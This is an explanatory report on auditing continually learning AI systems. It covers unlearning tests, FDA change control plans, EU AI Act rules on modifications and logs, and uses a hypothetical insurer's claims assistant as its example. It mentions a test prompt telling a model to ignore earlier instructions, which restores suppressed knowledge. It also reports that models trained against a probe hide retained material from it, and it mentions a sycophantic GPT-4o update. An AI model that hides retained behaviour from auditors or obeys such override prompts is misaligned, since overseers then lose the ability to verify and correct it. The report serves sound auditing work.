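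The published examples show how such a filter can mislead. One question is whether the invented geologist Hina Ameen holds a teaching post. The original model's answer correctly places her at the University of Karachi, but the filtered answer is that she has no tie to any educational institution. An answer like this about a real patient would be a false statement. In another example, the original answer is that an invented author's books are key resources in academic courses, and the filtered answer is that institutions around the world use her works as textbooks. The fact remains, but most of the wording has changed, which improves a score that counts missing words.

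In a system that keeps learning, the problem would grow with each update. When the insurer trains its assistant on travel claims, it also has to train the original model, because that model drafts the answers. The insurer would then be adding abilities to the version that learned from the letters.

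## Can it be shown that a behaviour was removed and not only suppressed?

The insurer can leave a doctor's letter out when it retrains, because the letter is a definite text. But the habit of offering less to claimants without a lawyer may come from thousands of files, none unfair on its own, and from more than one episode. The insurer therefore can't list the records in the forget set, and it has no agreed retrained model to use as a reference.

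Researchers usually get round this by choosing examples of the behaviour. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) explain that when the aim is to remove a capability, the forget set is a collection of examples that demonstrate it, whether or not the model trained on them. The insurer could write a few hundred claims with unfairly low offers and use those. What it removes and tests then depends on the examples it chose, so a form of the behaviour that nobody thought to write down may survive.

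A behaviour is suppressed if the system no longer shows it but still contains the means to produce it, and removed if those means are gone. Suppose the middle layers of the assistant's network still compute an offer of £600 for a claimant without a lawyer and £1,000 for the same claimant with one, and the last layers raise the lower figure to £1,000. The final offers are fair, but any update that disturbs the last layers could bring the low offers back. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, adds a level in between, at which the trace inside the model is weaker but not gone.

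For facts, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal exactly:

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Y is the true answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about the other. If the answer had been 1949, the unlearned weights should not differ in any predictable way. The definition only suits facts that nobody could guess. It doesn't fit the low offers, because a model can infer from ordinary text about bargaining that people without lawyers accept less. A more practical standard is that the assistant should react to later changes in the same way as an assistant that never had the habit.

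### What the methods change

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point on language models either. Lowering an answer's probability from 1% to 0.01% raises the loss by ln 100, or about 4.6, the same as lowering it from 100% to 1%. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) note in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* that the model eventually collapses. A variant called GradDiff adds ordinary training on the retain set to prevent this, though the two opposing gradients are hard to balance.

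Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats each unwanted answer as one that a user has rejected. Tiwary and colleagues credit its bounded objective with avoiding the runaway training of plain gradient ascent. Related methods also supply a replacement answer, either "I don't know" or a plausible alternative. The insurer would need a plausible alternative, because its assistant has to name an amount.

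Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the activations, the numbers that pass between layers while the model reads. It minimises

(squared distance from a random direction, on forget examples) + α · (squared distance from the original activations, on retain examples)

Later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the forbidden subject comes up. This may be acceptable for hazardous biology, where the goal is a useless answer, but the assistant still has to process claims from people without lawyers.

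All three methods can leave the underlying material in place. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) examined this in two seven-billion-parameter models by restoring parts of the original model one at a time. According to Lee, Kim and Jo's summary, the unlearning had changed how strongly the final layers used stored information but left the information itself intact.

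### Asking in another way

The easiest test is to rephrase the questions. An auditor could mention the missing lawyer in a different place, leave the lawyer's absence to be inferred from the claimant's letter, or switch from car accidents to travel claims. This matters because, in Yu and colleagues' experiment, unlearning one harmful wording often left the other in place.

This test is good at exposing suppression by prompt. *DUET* (2026) used 500 questions about Harry Potter. A standing instruction lowered a model's score on the material it was meant to forget from 40.0 to 4.5, but a test prompt telling the model to ignore earlier instructions raised it back to 37.6. The researchers also trained a model to imitate the instructed one without the instruction, and the same test prompt raised its score only from 6.0 to 7.3. An insurer that had dealt with the low offers by adding a sentence to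 the system prompt would probably fail this test. Passing it would show only that the behaviour did not appear under the phrasings the auditor tried.

### Traces inside the model

An auditor with access to the weights can look for information inside the model that doesn't appear in its answers. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, did this for 398 public models that had supposedly forgotten some of the invented authors in TOFU. They asked questions that referred to a forgotten author without naming them. They translated the activations of the middle and later layers into words and checked whether any part of the name was among the ten strongest candidates. They counted only questions where the model's answer did not include the name.

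Their score places each model between two reference points:

(rate in unlearned model − rate in retrained model) / (rate in original model − rate in retrained model)

If the name turns up on 60% of questions in the original model, 10% in the retrained one and 45% in the unlearned one, the score is 0.7. The median over all 398 models was 0.69, so a typical unlearned model had closed less than a third of the gap between the original and the retrained reference. The rate was higher than the reference's in 85% of the models, and the excess was statistically significant in 73%. NPO did best among the eight methods, with a median of 0.

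Lee, Kim and Jo transplant activations between models. At each layer, they first copy the retrained model's activations into the original model and measure the drop *a* in the log-probability of the correct answer. A large *a* means that the original model carries the fact at that layer. They then copy in the unlearned model's activations instead and measure the drop *b*. If unlearning erased the fact, *b* should be as large as *a*, and if it only hid the fact, *b* should be near zero. The score is the average of *b*/*a* across layers, with each ratio capped between 0 and 1 and weighted by *a*. For example, if *a* is 2 at one layer and 4 at another, and *b* is 2 and 1 at those layers, the score is (2 + 1)/6, or 0.5.

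*TULIP* (2026) objects that in transplants of this kind, the receiving model already knows the fact, so its later layers may supply the answer without using the transplanted activations. Lee, Kim and Jo's design partly addresses this objection because it ignores layers where the retrained model's activations cause almost no drop. Their score also separated 30 models trained on the forget set from 30 trained without it, at 0.971 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing.

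Both methods require a retrained reference model, and both look for facts, whereas an auditor checking for a habit needs to look for something else. Finding "no lawyer" in the assistant's activations would not prove that the habit remains, because the assistant uses that information to decide whom to write to. The auditor would have to find the lower amount, £600, in the middle layers when it does not appear in the message to the claimant.

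### Compressing the weights

Operators often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, and this can undo unlearning without any further training. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.48. In a format that keeps one decimal place, both values round to 0.5, so the change is lost. Song and colleagues cite work by Zhang and others (2025) in which such compression restored much of the forgotten knowledge.

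The test takes little computing time, and it also matters for the insurer's ordinary business, since a compressed assistant is a new system state. But it catches only suppression that depends on small changes to the weights, because a large change survives the rounding whether it removed the habit or suppressed it. Compression can also make a model write worse, and Lee, Kim and Jo warn that a falling score may then reflect damage instead of forgetting. The auditor should therefore apply the same compression to an assistant that never trained on A and compare the two.

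### Retraining on some facts and testing others

A relearning test briefly trains the unlearned model and measures how much of the removed knowledge returns. If the auditor trains and tests on the same facts, the model may simply learn them again. Deeb and Roger avoided this by splitting the forgotten facts into two groups, chosen so that knowing one does not help in guessing the other. They retrained Llama 3 8B on 628 questions from the first group and tested it on 157 from the second. If the model could again answer questions from the second group, the information must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

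The unlearning methods tested were GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers, with settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by at most 5%. For facts from the original pre-training, such as the years of historical events, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This figure somewhat overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. On questions with four options, an original accuracy of 70% and a ratio of 88% would mean about 62%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the model would have regained 81% of the original's lead over guessing.

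Deeb and Roger also checked that the test can find knowledge they had hidden on purpose. They taught a model random birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to withhold them. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays quickly brought it back to 83%.

The results were different for birthdays that a model had learned in ordinary fine-tuning. Less than 35% of the original accuracy returned after GradDiff or training on wrong answers, though most of it was again recoverable after RMU. This result is mildly encouraging for the insurer, which taught its assistant by fine-tuning, but it comes from one dataset.

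Song and colleagues' results on TOFU, where models also learn about the authors in fine-tuning, suggest that the settings matter at least as much as the method. They retrained models on some forgotten authors and tested them on others. After GradDiff, 80% of the forgotten answers returned with one group of settings and 2.5% with another. For RMU the figures were 69.5% and 0%. The resistant versions had also rated as deeply erased on Lee, Kim and Jo's transplant score, and the others as shallowly erased, so two very different tests agreed. An auditor therefore learns very little about the result from reading that an operator "used RMU".

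The traces that Song and colleagues found inside the models also predicted relapse. The stronger the trace, the fewer training steps a model needed to relearn what it had unlearned, with a rank correlation of −0.70. For single facts, predictions were close to chance. An auditor could measure these traces to warn that a model version is likely to relapse, but not to tell a patient whether the model will relearn her diagnosis.

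The probe stops being useful once developers train against it. When Song and colleagues did so, the average trace score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers that returned after retraining rose from 28% to 39%. The models had learned to keep the material in a form the probe did not detect. As with test questions, the auditor needs at least one probe that the insurer has not used in training.

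### Can't any behaviour be taught again?

An insurer that fails a relearning test may reply that the test itself taught the assistant to make low offers. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection to unlearning evaluations in general. Some evaluations give the model so much new information that they re-teach what they are meant to detect. Evaluations can also overstate how well unlearning worked.

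Several published results are open to the objection that retraining may have taught the model the information again rather than recovered it. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a secret that the researchers had edited out of a model returned after a single training step, but that step used the secret itself, and a model that had never seen a short secret might also learn it quickly. In the same study, 50 steps of training on background text that did not contain the secret failed to bring it back. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its own method scored close to perfect at first but did worse after the researchers retrained the model on the forget set, the data it was meant to forget. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) partly addresses the problem by retraining on data that do not directly contain the tested answers.

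A control model deals with more of it. The auditor gives the same training to a model that never had the knowledge, and counts only the difference:

excess recovery = recovery of the unlearned model − recovery of the control

Lee, Foote and colleagues trained a small language model on English and Korean text, and a control on English only. They then trained the first model to copy the control's outputs until the two were practically indistinguishable. When both were then trained on Korean, the first model learned it much faster. Tests of the models' answers before this retraining could hardly have revealed that the first model retained knowledge of Korean. The researchers found the same pattern with a model that had learned multiplication and division.

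The control is essential when testing for a habit. Deeb and Roger's separation works because knowing one birthday doesn't help a model guess another, but examples of low offers on car accidents could teach any assistant to make low offers on flooded kitchens. The insurer can build a control by training S_0 on B without A, then train the control and the unlearned assistant on the same 50 unfair examples. If the old gap in offers returned after 20 steps in the unlearned assistant but took 200 to appear in the control, that would be good evidence of suppression, provided that several runs with different random seeds agreed and the examples affected the control in the normal way. If both took 200 steps, the test would have found no hidden habit.

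Slow relearning can also mean that the unlearning damaged the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security. The version unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and the one unlearned with a variant of RMU regained 30. Some versions seemed resistant only because the whole model had collapsed. The auditor can check for this by teaching both assistants something harmless and new, such as a different letter format. If the unlearned assistant is slow to learn that too, its slow return to low offers is not evidence that the behaviour was removed.

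The comparison fails if the behaviour was already in the purchased model, because the control starts from the same model and so has the behaviour too. Another company's model would be a poor substitute, since it may learn faster or slower for unrelated reasons.

### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

Lee, Foote and colleagues found that a network with random starting weights, trained to copy the control's outputs, relearned Korean about as slowly as the control. This suggests that a developer could turn suppression into removal by first suppressing the behaviour with an ordinary method and then training a new network to imitate the result, a process called distillation. Because the new network learns only from the old one's outputs, it has no access to abilities that the old one retains but does not show.

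Training a new network takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried damaging the old one instead of discarding it:

new weights = (1 − α) · old weights + α · β · random noise

With α at 0.6, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value before the second term adds noise. The developer then repairs the damage by distillation. A larger α makes the removed behaviour harder to relearn but lengthens the repair. On the Korean and arithmetic tasks, the strongest settings resisted relearning about as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. They used 60% to 80% as much computation as retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

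The evidence for larger models is weaker. On the two-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B, the method made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn but lowered the score on a general knowledge exam by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers think their repair was too short, as it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

Distillation also copies whatever the suppression missed. If the old assistant still makes low offers when a claimant's letter is badly spelled, the new one can learn this from the old one's answers. Going back to S_0 and retraining without A is simpler for the insurer, unless the habit was already in S_0.

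### Leaving the material out from the start

If a model never sees the material, there is nothing to suppress. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They filtered the training data to keep the models from learning knowledge related to biological weapons, which they measured with harmless stand-in questions. One version of the filter used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents and a small classifier to decide which of these to discard. The stricter version discarded every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total.

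The filtered models kept their general abilities and resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens about the forbidden subject. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of earlier methods applied to finished models. Their results from training on ordinary encyclopedia articles matter more for a system that keeps learning. This training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

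Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation, but a developer that discovers a problem after release has to train the whole model again. The filtered models could still answer the questions when the researchers gave them the relevant passage, and none of the defences withstood the combination of such passages and retraining. The models were also weaker than other open models of similar size, and the tests covered only one field of knowledge.

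Filtering the training data may not even prevent the low offers. O'Brien and colleagues point to other studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes left models easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not for propensities, such as being rude or complying with harmful requests, which need no precise knowledge. Offering less to people who are unlikely to object is a propensity, so the insurer could discard every unfair file and still end up with an assistant that learns the habit from the rest.

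### What may the auditor write?

The table lists statements that an auditor of the claims assistant could defend after testing S_3, the version that followed the attempt to unlearn A.

| Test | If the habit appears | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased claims | "S_3 still makes lower offers when the claim is worded differently." | "We found no gap above 1 percentage point in the ten wordings we tried." |
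| Probe of the activations | "S_3 still works out a lower amount internally, although its offers are fair." | "We found no lower amount in the layers we examined." |
| Compression | "The gap returns in the compressed version, which the insurer should not use." | "The gap stays closed in this compressed format." |
| Relearning without a control | "The gap returned after 20 training steps. We cannot say whether S_3 had kept the habit or learned it anew." | "The gap did not return in the training we tried, and S_3 could still learn other things." |
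| Relearning with a control | "The habit returned far sooner than in an assistant that never trained on A, so the unlearning probably suppressed it." | "The habit returned no sooner than in the control. We found no sign that A's influence remains." |

As with checks on deleted data, a passed test is weaker evidence than a failed one. Deeb and Roger note that their test could miss facts if an unlearning method hid each one in a different part of the network. Training on travel claims could bring the habit back, so the auditor would also have to repeat the tests on S_4, with a control that had been trained on C too.

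## Can a regulator approve changes before they happen?

An auditor who tests S_3 and then S_4 can examine the change only after it has been made. Some regulators have tried approving changes in advance. The company describes its future updates and the tests they will have to pass, and once the regulator approves the description, the company can release those updates without applying again.

Medical devices provide the most detailed example. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A manufacturer normally has to apply again to change the device significantly. In 2019 the agency proposed an exception, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits this plan with the device, listing later changes that will need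 no new application. Congress gave these plans a basis in law in December 2022.

### The three parts of a plan

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan for an AI device should contain. The FDA's reissue of August 2025, under the same title, keeps the same three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it, and how often the manufacturer expects to make it.
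2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It fixes the pass marks in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change by itself, describes how the changes affect one another, and covers the effect of making all of them.

The 2024 text recommends a small number of specific changes, each with its own test. A manufacturer might retrain the model on more data from the same kinds of patients, accept images from another make of scanner, or improve results for a group of patients on whom it previously had too little data. The device must keep its intended use and, in general, its indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients it is meant for.

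A plan may include updates that software makes automatically, which the FDA also calls continuous learning. The agency says it will consider such plans but regards them as more complex. It suggests that manufacturers limit how far automatic updates can go and discuss them with the agency before applying. A plan may also let the device develop differently at each hospital. Such a plan must state which local conditions justify a change, and the information for users should describe the version running at their site. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that these provisions don't allow a manufacturer to let a device learn freely or to replace its model with any other.

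If the plan includes a change and the manufacturer follows the protocol, the manufacturer only has to document the change in its own records. If it departs from the protocol, it will probably need a new application. Changes outside the plan fall under the ordinary rules, which for many devices require an application when a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Altering the plan itself also generally requires an application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the August reissue also covers when a change still requires a new submission, with a flowchart and example scenarios.

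### A monitor with fewer false alarms

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive care program that monitors signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the program to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of unstable episodes it detects) stays within a fixed margin of the original device's.

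The guidance uses letters for the values, so the following numbers are only an illustration. If the original device detects 90% of episodes and the margin is 2 percentage points, the floor is 88%. Suppose a retrained version detects 179 of 200 test episodes, or 89.5%. This is above the floor, but it could be luck. The standard error is √(0.895 · 0.105/200), or about 2.2 points, so the lower 95% limit is

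89.5 − 1.645 · 2.2 ≈ 85.9%

and the update fails. If the version detects 1,790 of 2,000 episodes, which is the same share, the standard error shrinks to 0.7 points and the lower limit rises to 88.4%. The update then passes, as long as it also significantly reduces false alarms. The manufacturer can release it after revising the instructions and informing users.

In a second scenario, the retrained model is no better at detecting instability, but it can now predict instability before it begins. The plan has no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer must submit a new application before claiming this ability. The manufacturer knows to apply because it noticed the new ability. A model could also develop a harmful behavior that no test in the plan measures, and the update would pass.

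One update made under such a plan was to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the statistical targets set for the original device. The developers tested it on patients whose data they had not used for training, and checked that it did no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. Fibresolve's weights stay locked between controlled releases, so it does not learn from use.

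### Few devices have a plan

Plans are still rare. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 72% of these plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: the three parts above and a way of notifying users. Dabek and colleagues call the low number a possible missed opportunity and suspect there are unidentified barriers.

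Devices that learn continuously appear to be rarer still. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after release, says manufacturers generally lock their devices once they are authorised, and that even changes within a plan go through controlled validation. The figures Eglovitch reports do not show how many plans allow automatic updates, so there could be exceptions.

A locked device gradually becomes less accurate as patients and clinical practice change. *AEGIS* adds that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture this gradual decline, because it is not a reportable event. Updating a device under a plan with regular testing could therefore be safer than never updating it.

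### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

Before releasing a system that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the provider has to show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes the changes that the EU made in July 2026.

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any such modification. For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation. Point 2(f) of Annex IV requires this description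 to cover the changes to the system and its performance, and the technical means of keeping the system compliant.

The recitals, which explain the Act's provisions, narrow the exemption slightly. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, the provider must have determined the changes in advance and assessed them during the conformity assessment. Changes that may require a new assessment include, for example, a new operating system or software architecture, according to the recital.

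This looks much like the FDA's scheme, but it differs in who checks the plan and how specific the plan has to be.

| | FDA plan | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the planned changes | The FDA | For most uses listed in Annex III, the provider itself |
| Required detail | Specific changes, test methods and pass marks | A "detailed description", together with the testing procedures and signed test reports |
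| New intended purpose | New application | New assessment |
| Comparison for each new version | The original and the last modified version | The Act's requirements |

For many high-risk systems, no regulator approves changes beforehand. Providers of most systems in Annex III, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, assess their own compliance, although the Commission can change this. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* adds that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must define its planned changes. A provider could write "periodic retraining to maintain accuracy" and argue that this covers nearly any change. The FDA would expect the plan to include the data, the method and the standard the updated system must meet.

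The requirements for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Under Article 111(2), most systems released before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A provider could therefore stay outside the rules by leaving an earlier system's design unchanged, but a provider that updates its system every week would have to judge when the updates amount to a significant change.

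The claims assistant would probably not be high-risk, because Annex III includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not settling car and home insurance claims. If the insurer used the same model to price health insurance, it would need to document its planned changes or repeat the conformity assessment after each substantial modification.

European law on medical devices may also adopt change control plans. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell devices with fixed models. The reform would permit planned changes, but only those a manufacturer can anticipate when applying, and anticipating changes is often impossible for innovative systems.

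### Aviation is outside the exemption

Section B of Annex I to the AI Act lists the safety laws for several kinds of transport, including drones, cars, ships and trains. Under Article 2(2), most of the Act, including the exemption in Article 43(4), does not apply directly to high-risk AI in products covered by these laws.

Article 108 requires EU authorities to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when they adopt aviation rules on AI safety components. The exemption for systems that continue to learn, in Article 43(4), is in a different section of the Act from those requirements, so aviation rules do not automatically have to include it. A manufacturer that wanted a drone's collision-avoidance system to keep learning in flight would need a basis in aviation law, because it could not rely on Article 43(4).

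### Many small changes

Advance approval could fail even if every update stays within the approved limits. If each version of the patient monitor only had to keep its sensitivity within 2 percentage points of the previous version's, five updates could lower it from 90% to 80%.

To address this, the FDA recommends that manufacturers compare each new version with both the last version and the original. A minimum based on the original stays at 88% no matter how many updates follow, although a version slightly below it will occasionally pass because of testing error.

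The floor only guards against losses that the plan measures. Suppose 5% of unstable episodes involve a rare heart condition. The monitor's sensitivity for these episodes could drop from 90% to 50% while overall sensitivity fell by only 2 percentage points (0.05 × 40). Checking subgroups would reveal this drop. But if the manufacturer compares each subgroup only with the previous version, as the description of the Fibresolve update suggests, small losses within a subgroup can still add up over successive updates.

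Planned changes can also interact. Three optional changes allow eight versions of a device, and ten allow 1,024, even if their order makes no difference, so nobody will test every version in advance. A manufacturer should instead test the complete version it is about to release, because changes that look beneficial alone can cause problems together, as they did in OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Keeping the list of planned changes short, as the FDA recommends, also reduces the number of possible combinations.

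A changed version can replace the original as the point of comparison. Some manufacturers get a device authorised by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a plan, the law requires them to compare their device with the version from before the plan's changes. But once the FDA has cleared the changed device through a new application, other manufacturers can compare their devices with that version. Losses could then accumulate across applications, although the agency would review each one.

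The AI Act defines a substantial modification as "a change" to a system, and neither Article 3(23) nor Article 43(4) explains how to add up small ones. A numerical limit would catch some gradual changes. If a provider commits to at least 88% accuracy, starts at 90% and loses 0.3 points with each update, it breaks the commitment at the seventh update, when accuracy falls to 87.9%. Other requirements are harder to express as a number. Suppose each update makes the system's explanations slightly vaguer, until staff can no longer tell when to overrule it. There may be no single update at which human oversight stops being effective. A provider can avoid this problem by comparing each update with the last version that went through a full assessment.

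Under Article 44, a certificate from an outside body lasts at most five years for systems under Annex I and four for those under Annex III, and extending it requires a reassessment. But a system that changes every five hours, as Cursor's Composer can, would go through about 7,000 versions in four years. Providers that assess their own systems have no certificate to renew.

### A deletion request that nobody planned for

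Suppose a hospital withdraws the manufacturer's permission to use 400 of the 20,000 records that trained the patient monitor. The manufacturer's plan covers retraining with more data to reduce false alarms, but not retraining after removing data for legal reasons. The manufacturer then needs a new application only if the deletion could significantly affect the monitor's safety or effectiveness.

The number of deleted records is a poor guide to how much the model will change. The 400 records are only 2% of the total, but they might include 300 of the 500 examples of a rare heart rhythm, or 60%. The manufacturer has to build and test the new version before it knows how much has changed. If the new version needs a new application, the manufacturer has to decide whether to withdraw the device in the meantime or keep using a model that learned from the deleted records. Going back to an earlier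 version helps only if that version had not learned from them.

A manufacturer cannot foresee a particular request, but it can foresee that requests will come. It could propose a change with these limits:

- It retrains from a stored starting point, using the same code and settings, without the deleted records.
- The deletion removes no more than 5% of all records and no more than 10% of those for any listed condition.
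- The new version meets the existing floors for sensitivity and false alarms, overall and for each condition.
- Any larger deletion requires a new application.

The FDA might not accept this, because its guidance describes suitable changes as those intended to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, and this change is meant to respect the hospital's decision. The manufacturer could argue that the limits are meant to maintain safety.

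A similar plan could work under the AI Act because, by the definition in Article 3(23), a change planned for in the initial assessment is not a substantial modification. The provider would therefore not need the exemption for systems that continue to learn. That exemption fits deletions less well, since Recital 128 describes automatic adaptation and a deletion is a deliberate intervention.

Approval under either scheme would show that the new version is safe enough to use. The tests in the plan measure performance, so they cannot show that the records no longer influence the model. In the example, retraining is enough to show this, provided someone can verify the retraining. If the manufacturer used a faster unlearning method, the plan would need a separate test for removal.

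### A model without one purpose

The patient monitor can fail in two main ways, by missing an unstable patient or by giving a false alarm. A general-purpose language model can fail in far more ways, and an update for one task can affect others, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment.

One response is to measure more behaviours. Suppose a plan contains 200 independent tests, and a harmless update has a 5% chance of failing each one. Its chance of passing all of them is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,000, so the plan would block nearly every update. For a harmless update to pass all 200 tests 95% of the time, its chance of failing each one must be about 0.026%. Achieving this with the same margins and the same protection against bad updates would take roughly 2.4 times as many cases per test. That increase is substantial but manageable, so knowing which behaviours to test is a bigger obstacle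 than testing many of them.

A company can reduce this problem by seeking approval for only one use of the model, so that its plan does not have to predict how the model behaves on unrelated tasks. The insurer's plan could allow monthly retraining on water damage claims and require the gap between offers to claimants with and without lawyers to stay below 1 percentage point on a fresh set of paired claims. It could also limit the assistant to drafting offers and require staff to approve each one.

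The insurer still depends on the developer of its base model. Under the FDA's protocol, a manufacturer describes its training data and retraining methods, which the insurer could not do for another company's updates. It could plan to keep its current base model and treat any replacement as a new system. If it rents access to the model, this works only as long as the developer keeps offering that version unchanged.

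## What do logs, audits and deletion duties establish in practice?

A plan accepted in advance covers only the changes a company expected. For other changes, an auditor depends on evidence that other legal duties require while the system is in use, such as event logs, monitoring reports, published risk assessments and deletion records. No single duty provides evidence of all four things the auditor needs to know: what the system is now, what changed, why it changed, and whether what was removed is gone.

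The claims assistant probably falls outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. But suppose the insurer also adapts its model to price health insurance, which is a high-risk use. This pricing assistant retrains every night on staff corrections to its quotes. In March it quotes a self-employed plumber a suspiciously high premium.

### What an event log contains

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may become a risk or undergo a substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). They must also support the provider's monitoring after release and let the organisation using the system check how it operates.

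The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces from a distance. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. None of these entries shows what the system has learned.

Logs usually contain inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*. The auditor can use the version number to identify the model state that produced the plumber's premium. To find out how that state treats other self-employed customers, the auditor has to test it, which is possible only if the insurer kept a copy of it.

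The same paper argues that such logs are insufficient where people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody exercised. This gap is more serious for a system that learns from corrections. If the log shows that a quote went out unchanged, an employee may have checked it and agreed, or may have approved it without reading it, and the nightly training treats both cases as approval.

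Article 12 can also be read more widely. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* connects it with experiment tracking, data versioning and identifiers for each training run, which would let someone trace a behaviour to the training data and reconstruct how the model was made. The main argument for this reading is that an update can amount to a substantial modification, and a log that omits updates cannot help anyone identify such a modification. The main objection is that the Act puts most of this information in the technical documentation instead. The narrower reading seems to fit the text better on training data, but there is a good case that the log must at least record when each update happened and which version it produced.

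### What the technical documentation adds

The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires technical documentation to identify the system's version and its relation to previous ones. The documentation must also describe the training data, their origin and "relevant changes made by the provider" over the system's lifecycle, and include signed test reports. These records help an auditor establish what changed, but the auditor could not replay an update from them, because the annex requires only a general description of the datasets.

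The wording also allows some leeway when a system learns from use. The insurer could describe the nightly retraining once, as a change determined in advance, and argue that it makes no further relevant changes itself. Its documentation would then cover how the pricing assistant learns, but not what it learned on any particular night.

Under the Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, providers must keep logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and technical documentation until ten years after the system's release. If the plumber complains in October about a quote from March, the insurer may have lawfully deleted the log that identifies which version produced the quote, but it would still have to keep the documents describing how it built the system.

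Under Article 21, an authority that makes a reasoned request can obtain the information and documentation needed to demonstrate that the system complies with the Act, along with any logs that the provider controls. The article does not give customers this access, and it does not expressly mention old checkpoints or training files.

### Systems that learn from their own output

Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that feedback loops can also make a model less robust, because its outputs change the data it later receives.

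A simple calculation shows why such loops are easy to underestimate. Suppose the pricing assistant quotes self-employed customers *g* pounds too much. Staff remove a share *c* of the excess, the assistant learns the corrected price, and each night's new files add another *b* pounds of excess for unrelated reasons. Then

g_tomorrow = (1 − c) · g_today + b

and the excess settles at b/c. If staff remove half of it and *b* is £20, the excess settles at £40. If they come to trust the assistant and remove only a fifth, it gradually rises to £100, although nobody has changed the training procedure. An insurer that tested its safeguard on a single night would see staff corrections halving the error, and might conclude that it had dealt with the loop.

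The duty concerns how the provider develops the system, so the evidence it produces mainly describes the design and the measures taken. The article does not prescribe a test, but the insurer could have staff price a random sample of applications without seeing the assistant's quotes, then train a copy of the assistant on those prices. If the copy's excess were much lower, the loop would be a likely cause. This would help explain why the system changed, which the other duties barely address.

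### Monitoring after release

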